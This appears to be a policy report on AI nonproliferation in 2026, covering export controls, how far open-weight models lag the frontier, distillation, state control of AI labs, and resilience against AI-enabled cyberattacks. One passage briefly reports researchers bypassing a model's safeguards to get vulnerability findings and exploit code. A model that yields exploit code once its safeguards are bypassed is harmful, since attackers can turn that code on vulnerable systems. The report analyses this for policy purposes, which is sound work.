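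The number of chips needed for a given AI capability also falls over time. Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a given bomb design needs, while AI developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making it easier to build a capable model. Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling unusually fast.

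That is the price of using a model, so it doesn't measure how quickly training is getting cheaper. But it matters to anyone who already has the weights. If the number of chips needed for a job fell tenfold each year, a job that took 1,000 chips this year would take 10 in two years. The number may fall more slowly, since part of the drop in price probably comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Even so, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller installations.

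Narayanan and Kapoor expect enforcement to escalate because criminals can ignore licensing rules and monitoring large data centers becomes less useful as smaller ones become sufficient. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would then have to restrict open-weight models, paid access to hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor call today's chip controls "modest" and object much more to these later steps. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop. Governments can stop partway, but if each measure becomes less effective over time, its supporters will have a reason to ask for another.

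Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about relying on a few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A flaw in a dominant AI model could likewise expose every product built on it. If the model's weights leaked, a country that had relied on secrecy would have few other defenses. Only employees of a few companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires.

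Hendrycks and colleagues can answer part of this, since they propose several layers of protection and don't rely on secrecy alone. They also emphasize that publishing weights is irreversible. A government can allow the release of a harmless model later if it was wrong to hold it back, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. This is a good reason for caution about the most dangerous models, but a much weaker reason to restrict open models in general.

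### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would hide their messages. For years, companies could generally sell mass-market encryption software abroad only with keys of up to 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. The government also proposed that encryption software include a way for officials to read private messages, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the code for one encryption method on T-shirts.

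Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and strong encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the old rules were still causing harm in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using weak encryption that developers had added to satisfy the export rules.

The encryption precedent fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. Encryption programs were small, ran on ordinary computers and used published mathematics, so foreigners could write their own. But a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and a foreign developer needs many chips to train a replacement. Encryption also mostly protects people, while a model that could design a pathogen might lead to many deaths.

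The legal part of the precedent may not carry over either. Courts were willing to treat computer code as speech, but in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. He still thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

### How long a lead lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates the frontier lead by taking the date on which a developer published a model's weights and finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. The difference is the open-weight model's lag:

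| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

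A lag of three or four months probably understates the leading laboratories' advantage. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Some developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. The comparison also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, so the estimates disagree about whether it has been shrinking since then.

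Laboratories also have models they haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival that is three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the company. A state that works with the company could use that lead, as the recent discoveries about encryption suggest. But China's best private models may also be better than its open ones, which would narrow the gap between the two countries.

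Model rankings can change within weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 when it came out on October 23, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than three weeks later and moved well ahead. The best American models therefore lead the best Chinese ones by probably three months to a year, depending on the models and tests used.

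### Followers that learn from the leader

Chinese developers may keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model on them. Many companies use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but distilling a competitor's model often breaks the competitor's terms of use.

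In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and got around blocks by sending requests through middlemen. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think it significantly reduces the time and money they need.

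Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. But worked solutions from a strong model can be far more useful than ordinary web pages, so volume alone is not a good measure of how much distillation matters. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, but object to its use on this scale to extract abilities that American companies had restricted.

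Both sides of the nonproliferation debate can use these facts. Critics can point out that anyone who pays to use a closed model can copy some of its abilities. Defenders can answer that a follower who depends on the leader's outputs will find it hard to overtake the leader, and would fall further behind if the leader blocked distillation. If American companies get much better at blocking distillation and Chinese companies still trail by three or four months, the defenders' argument will look much weaker.

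Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests another reason the leaders might stay ahead. Companies that host their own models can train them directly on users' feedback, and they earn revenue they can invest in the next model. Developers get no feedback or revenue from people who run downloaded copies of their models.

### What chip controls and a few months can achieve

The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that controls on chips, memory and networking equipment raise China's costs and delay its models, giving the United States time to deploy its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that developers can partly compensate with more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did.

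Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. They think the controls may have sped this up by pushing China to build a cheaper industry of its own. When Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them.

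A narrowing gap doesn't prove that chip controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. Model scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, it has more power to write software or do AI research. Chip controls can preserve that advantage even when the models are almost equally good. This is the best argument for the controls, though it supports them more as a way to compete with China than as a way to keep AI from terrorists.

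The value of a few months depends on what happens in that time. If AI research sped up tenfold, a six-month lead could briefly be worth five years of ordinary progress. Kapoor and Narayanan expect no such speedup, but they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Four months may be enough for a software company to fix flaws that a new model has found, but a government will need years to replace all its vulnerable encryption. Critics and defenders of nonproliferation could therefore agree to a short delay if somebody had a specific plan for using it.

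### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describe the events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | An executive order called for voluntary government review of leading models and disclaimed any licensing requirement |
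| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model |
| June 26 | OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
| June 30 | The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models |
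| July 8 | Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and kept it secret |

The June 12 order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. Some of them are presumably citizens now, but a lasting ban would still have kept many engineers from using their own company's best models.

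The government issued the order after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Chinese model from Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order withheld only what attackers could already get elsewhere. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more harmless programming requests to be refused.

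The order showed that a government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model almost immediately, but it couldn't keep others from catching up. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a higher overall score than Fable 5 when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, less than five months after Fable 5 came out. The score covers general ability, so Kimi might still have been weaker at finding software vulnerabilities.

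Foreign competitors also used the episode in their marketing. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could run it themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to Washington, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, which at most affected the release's timing and marketing. They are more convincing on the broader point that customers abroad now have a reason not to depend on American models that could disappear overnight.

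A voluntary review quickly turned into government approval, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about escalation. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI cooperated but didn't want such reviews to become the long-term default. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it lets companies share them with other governments. A president could use such a system to favor friendly companies, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts.

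Supporters of nonproliferation can fairly reply that this restriction was badly designed. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also asks for laws that apply equally to all leading developers. Such laws would address the secrecy and favoritism, but not the foreign models that could already do the same things.

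Restricting those models would take further steps, which some officials are considering. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have warned against broad limits on open models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) warns that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. An American ban on open weights would stop releases like Amazon Ergo but leave the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro available to anyone outside American jurisdiction. To keep the most dangerous models unpublished, the United States would need China's agreement, and the AI agreements that Trump and Xi announced this autumn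 don't cover open weights.

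## The dispute over a Manhattan Project or nationalization

Export controls and licences leave AI development to private companies. Some strategists want the US government to direct the work, as it did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Others want it to own part of the companies. The proposals differ in what the state would control and in whether they aim to win a race or to restrain those racing.

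### What the state would own, fund and keep secret

The best-known official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission's 12 members approved the report unanimously in November 2024. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most people would call superintelligence.

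Under the recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for military purchasing. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before others. Despite its name, the program looks more like a huge purchasing program than a new government laboratory like Los Alamos.

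Aschenbrenner was more specific about the organization in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presented government control mainly as a forecast, expecting Washington to take charge by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone liked the idea. He didn't think this had to mean literal nationalization. The laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He also wanted allies to join through an arrangement like the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear research.

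Partial public ownership has different aims. Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), a seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the shares and could never sell them. Sanders wanted the public to receive dividends and be able to vote against harmful developments, such as those that would destroy many jobs. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but President Trump was also talking about federal stakes that would make the public a "partner" in the industry.

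In July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that would be worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes such deals as something companies give up to avoid political attacks, and notes that Trump had already taken government stakes in Intel and US Steel. A 5% stake would give the government few votes, but also a financial reason to be lenient in regulating OpenAI.

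| Proposal | What the state would own | Who would pay | Who would do the work | What would become secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's program | Unspecified | Congress, through contracts | AI, cloud and data center companies | Unspecified |
| Aschenbrenner's "Project" | Perhaps nothing outright, but it would have control | Congress, with trillions of dollars for chips and power | A few hundred researchers at a secure site | Model weights and research methods |
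| Sanders's bill | 50% of the companies' stock, with voting rights | The companies, through the tax | The companies' present staff | Nothing new |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% of OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's present staff | Nothing new |

Some writers want full nationalization. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men should not own it. On the other side, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution has led to demands for central management or public ownership, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

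### What made the atomic bomb a suitable state project

The Manhattan Project had a goal that physicists could define, which was to bring enough uranium or plutonium together fast enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Neither material existed in useful quantities, so whoever ran the huge plants that produced them controlled the bomb. Secrecy caused few practical problems because the armed forces were the only customer.

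AGI is a much vaguer goal than an atomic bomb. The Trinity test of July 1945 showed within seconds that the plutonium design worked. No test could show so clearly that a system surpasses the best people at every task, and officials might argue for years about whether they had finished. A government would know when it had achieved a narrower goal, such as building an AI that breaks a particular cipher, but that would be an ordinary intelligence program with better tools and wouldn't require taking over the AI laboratories.

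AI also has many customers who pay for much of its development. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's calculation that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. Investors had committed roughly that much annually to Stargate, a single private data center venture. Lack of money is therefore a weak reason for a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But Aschenbrenner envisioned spending a trillion dollars in one year, about ten times the Manhattan Project's peak. A government that kept the best models for itself would also have to replace some of the money that customers and investors now provide.

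Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, but controlling them does little to contain a model once it is trained. A DX rating could put a government project ahead of every other American buyer, though it couldn't compel factories in Taiwan, which make most of the best AI chips.

Secrecy would be harder to achieve than in the 1940s. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission by 1940, before anyone had built a reactor. AI researchers have published their methods for years, and companies in several countries are already building similar models. The Manhattan Project's secrecy was also incomplete. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The best-guarded project of the war thus gave the United States a four-year lead. An AI project that began with a lead of three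 months to a year would probably gain much less time, unless AI improved itself very quickly during that lead.

### Objections from the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about central control of AI in general. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute places governments at the top of a hierarchy of control, followed by model developers, application developers, organizations that deploy AI, and individual users. They usually want control at the lowest level that works. They accept that stopping an uncontrollable superintelligence might require concentrated power, but they worry more about people using AI for terrorism, to undermine democracy, or to exploit others. They think defending against those dangers requires spreading power and resources more widely. They regard the tension between concentrating and spreading power as inescapable and doubt that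 a compromise would work.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation because they expect it to lead to reliance on one model and a lack of outside scrutiny, and a merged national laboratory would be an extreme case of both. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, which would limit where researchers work and how freely they can leave on the basis of a forecast that many experts dispute.

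Other objections can be inferred from their account of diffusion. An atomic bomb was ready for its one purpose when it left the laboratory, but a state project that delivered the world's best AI model on time would have completed only the invention. A few hundred researchers at a guarded site would also struggle to learn what a hospital or a shipyard needs.

Secrecy could then make the United States lose its advantage in using AI. Suppose a state project withheld each new model from businesses for two years, while Chinese companies kept publishing models three months to a year behind the American frontier. The newest American model that a business could buy would be 12 to 21 months behind the best Chinese one. American firms would either use worse AI than their competitors or rely on Chinese models, even though the project was intended to defeat China.

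Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish, but only after the most dangerous period has passed. His example is Boeing, which built the B-47 bomber for the Air Force and later used the technology in its 707 airliner. The B-47 first flew in 1947, and the 707 began carrying passengers in 1958. A delay like that may be acceptable if AI brings a decisive military advantage, but it would be very damaging if national power depends mainly on adoption. The diffusion objections are weakest against a project with a purely military goal such as codebreaking, which needs few users.

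### Whether a state project would invite sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a Manhattan Project for nearly the opposite reason. They think superintelligence could give one state power over all the others, and that China would therefore not wait while the United States built it. A public project would reveal Washington's intentions to Beijing and invite the sabotage that their form of deterrence relies on.

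In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three kinds of strategy for preventing such an attack. A state can protect or hide its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that it need not attack. A government could guard a data center better than a company could. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent because a victim of secret sabotage may not know whom to punish. Reassurance would be especially hard for a program whose official purpose was "racing to" AGI, in the commission's words. Even Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits would require rivals to give up their own superintelligence projects and trust the winner to keep its word.

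However, a private laboratory close to building superintelligence would give China much the same motive to attack. State control makes matters worse mainly by removing doubt about the government's intentions and by gathering researchers and chips that are now spread among competing companies. The objection is therefore as much to a race for dominance as to public ownership, and it barely applies to a 5% stake or Sanders's fund.

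### Why advocates still want government control

Advocates' most practical argument is about theft. Aschenbrenner thinks no company could protect its model weights if China made stealing them its top intelligence priority. He wants strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified information, and physical protection for data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a program, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents in them or other access to them. It also concedes that creating a national project would not be easy.

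If that description is roughly right, the laboratories need much more help from the government. But the government could provide intelligence, vet staff and set security standards without merging the companies, much as it does for firms that make military aircraft. Strict rules could also drive away talented people, since many of the laboratories' researchers were born abroad. The Manhattan Project handled this problem by taking some risks. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, when he was still a citizen of Italy, which was at war with the United States.

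A single developer might also find it easier to slow down. Aschenbrenner fears that competing companies would rush through the period in which AI improves itself, because each would expect the others to keep going if it stopped. A single project could postpone a training run for three months if its safety tests gave unclear results. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions. Normal-technology critics expect the changes to take decades, so they have no reason to agree that regulation would be too slow.

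Whether the project would slow down depends on what its leaders believe about their rivals. In Aschenbrenner's example, officials are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. They would then face the same pressure as a company with a competitor, and no other American laboratory would be left to try a more careful approach. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent. The Manhattan Project itself began badly. Fermi waited months for his first $6,000 of public money. The American uranium committee ignored a British report of March 1941 that concluded a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December.

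Aschenbrenner's argument about private power is harder to answer. A company that controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and nobody elected its chief executive. He points out that AI companies' special arrangements for restraining their leaders "collapsed the first time they were tested". The obvious case is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. Courts, elections and the military's habit of refusing illegal orders have lasted far longer. Ackerman and Sanders share his worry about private control, though their politics are very different from his.

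But merging the companies would put the combined laboratory under the executive branch and remove competitors that now limit one another, so it would not disperse that power. Neither the vice president nor most of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid repeating that and suggests requiring Senate confirmation for the new project's senior officials, but he acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out the other checks. Until somebody does, state control would replace one kind of concentrated power with another. That is easier to defend if superintelligence is close than if AI companies are merely becoming very large, a problem for which governments already have competition law and taxes.

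### How extraordinary the government's actions were in 2026

The American government already had considerable influence over AI companies in 2026 without owning or merging them. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a way to judge such influence. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

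- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harms that somebody expects and not harms that have happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government through emergency powers, executive orders or other unilateral action.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but it needs stronger justification for each one it has. A precautionary measure also needs stronger justification if a less restrictive policy could address the same danger.

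Kapoor and Narayanan cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of state control over AI. The Pentagon announced it in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label normally protects military systems from suppliers that a hostile country might have compromised.

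The designation fits the third mark most clearly. The executive branch punished an American company over contract terms without asking Congress for new authority, although the company could challenge the decision in court. The designation was also precautionary, since it concerned what a supplier might do. The second mark fits less well, because the dispute was over the Pentagon's own use of Claude, not criminals who might misuse it. But the designation also affected military contractors that used Claude and were not part of the dispute. For a critic of nationalization, the episode is a warning about who would decide how a state laboratory's models were used.

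The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) is much milder than a Manhattan Project or nationalization. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published it on September 29 and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, and SpaceX's xAI signed it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

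The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
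| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A company could meet the December deadlines by hiring people and publishing a plan. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the last item is only an aim.

The accord is partly precautionary, and the White House negotiated it without Congress. But it has no legal force, and much of it concerns the companies' responsibility for their own products, so it ranks low on all three marks. Kapoor and Narayanan had similarly placed a rumored order on voluntary pre-release testing near the bottom of their scale. The main reason to doubt this ranking is that the companies' promises may not be fully voluntary, since the same government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The White House is considering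 whether to make the accord binding. If it did so by executive order, the third mark would apply much more strongly than if Congress passed a law after public debate.

Some proposals would change the industry much more than the designation of Anthropic did, yet look better by the same procedural test. The commission asked Congress to create its AGI program, and Sanders's fund would also need legislation, so legislators would have to vote openly for either one and could later repeal it. Even Aschenbrenner expects to need Congress, because no president could find trillions of dollars for chips and power plants without it.

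## Resilience as an alternative to restricting access

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments would have less need for extraordinary powers if society could cope better with the harm that AI makes possible. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, and they think restricting access gains a little time at best. Their case depends partly on whether defenders can fix weaknesses as fast as attackers learn to exploit them, and a lot of evidence about that has emerged in 2026.

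### What resilience means

Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition from two legal scholars. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, call it the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and illustrate it with an electricity network in a storm. A resilient network loses power in few homes and restores it quickly to those that do lose it. They compare resilience with three other ways to govern a new technology:

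| | Lets the technology go ahead | Restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (a genetically modified flu virus) |
| Acts after harm | Resilience (AI) | Liability (an accident with a self-driving car) |

Five years before ChatGPT, Marchant and Stevens assigned AI to the technologies to be managed through resilience because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". They thought early detection and "kill switches" would be enough. But they accepted that the case for precaution is much stronger when harm is likely to be serious and irreversible. A government that feared that AI could help someone release an engineered virus might therefore use their table to argue for restricting AI.

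In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor widen the definition. They want resilience to make harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights, as well as less severe. Much of their agenda therefore consists of preparations:

| Group | Examples | Could it make a superintelligence harder to control? |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labor markets | No |
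| Groundwork for defenses and policy | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers, more technical experts in government | No |
| Defenses useful whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who adopt AI | No |
| Defenses suited to normal technology | Open model releases, wide access to AI for defense, several regulators instead of one | Possibly |

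Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people who disagree about AI's future can agree on the first three groups. They recommend pursuing the last group "cautiously" while preparing to change course. But a government that reversed its support for open models could stop only future releases.

### Defenses where the harm occurs

A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model often can't distinguish them from harmless ones. Someone planning a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, may ask for a persuasive email, but so may someone in marketing. The attacker's other steps, such as reading the target's public profiles, also look harmless individually. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that refusals can deter casual attackers but can't be the main defense.

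Normal-technology critics would put defenses against online scams at the point of attack. An email filter can catch a suspicious message, and a browser can block the fake website it links to. A bank can delay an unusual payment until the customer confirms it. These measures work the same way whether the attacker used an American model, a downloaded Chinese one or no AI at all.

Biological attacks also require materials, equipment and practical skill. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Screening is itself a restriction on access, but it applies to physical goods, which people can't copy or download. It works well only if nearly all suppliers take part, because a buyer refused by one company can try another.

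A drawback of resilience is that thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities each have to install their own protection, whereas a government can restrict a hosted model by giving orders to one company. An institution with weak protection stays exposed even if the others are well protected.

### Why bug-finding tools have favored defenders

The offense-defense balance is how much attackers gain from a capability compared with defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from automated tools that search software for flaws. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail. For years, such tools have been far better than unaided people at finding some kinds of flaws, and anyone can download them.

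Tools that find software flaws came to be used mainly for defense. A developer can run them on unfinished code and fix a flaw before any customer installs the program, and usually has deeper access to the system than an outsider. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to help defenders in the same way. They warn that models unable to find flaws would be useless to defenders, while determined attackers could train their own models to find them.

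They admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early days of the internet, computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The comparison with fuzzers is also imperfect. A fuzzer usually reports a failure, which a skilled person then has to work out how to exploit. Current AI agents can do part of that work, so they may help unskilled attackers more than fuzzers did.

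### More recorded flaws in 2026

The public catalog of software vulnerabilities passed 100,000 new entries for 2026 in November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). That is more than double the 2025 total, and the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic, November 2026). Most of these flaws were probably in the software already, so the increase may mean that software is becoming safer.

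The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited flaws. On these figures, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws of 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a much smaller count by Google, which rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

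Attackers do not especially favor flaws that AI finds. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study flaws that software companies have already fixed. An update shows what changed in a program, which reveals where the flaw was. In one case, an AI agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more groups were within seven.

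A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose a company publishes a flaw and its fix on the same day, and a customer installs updates at regular intervals. The table gives the average number of days for which the customer is open to attack:

| Days attackers need after publication | Customer updates every 30 days | Customer updates every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 0.6 |
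| 1 | 14.0 | 2.6 |

The customer with monthly updates is exposed for more than twice as long if attackers speed up from 14 days to four. Weekly updates remove most of that exposure without restricting anyone's AI. But many organizations patch much more slowly. *Exploited Vulnerabilities Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026) puts the usual delay at three months, which is about how far open models lag behind the best closed ones.

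### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Microsoft has shown that a large company can make repairs at this scale, though its customers still had to install the updates. It fixed over 1,400 security flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026).

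Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, often depends on a few volunteers called maintainers. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

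| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | Share fixed | Not known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that have been fixed has doubled, but the number still unfixed has tripled. An attacker who independently finds an unfixed flaw may be able to exploit it, and such discoveries become more likely as open models improve.

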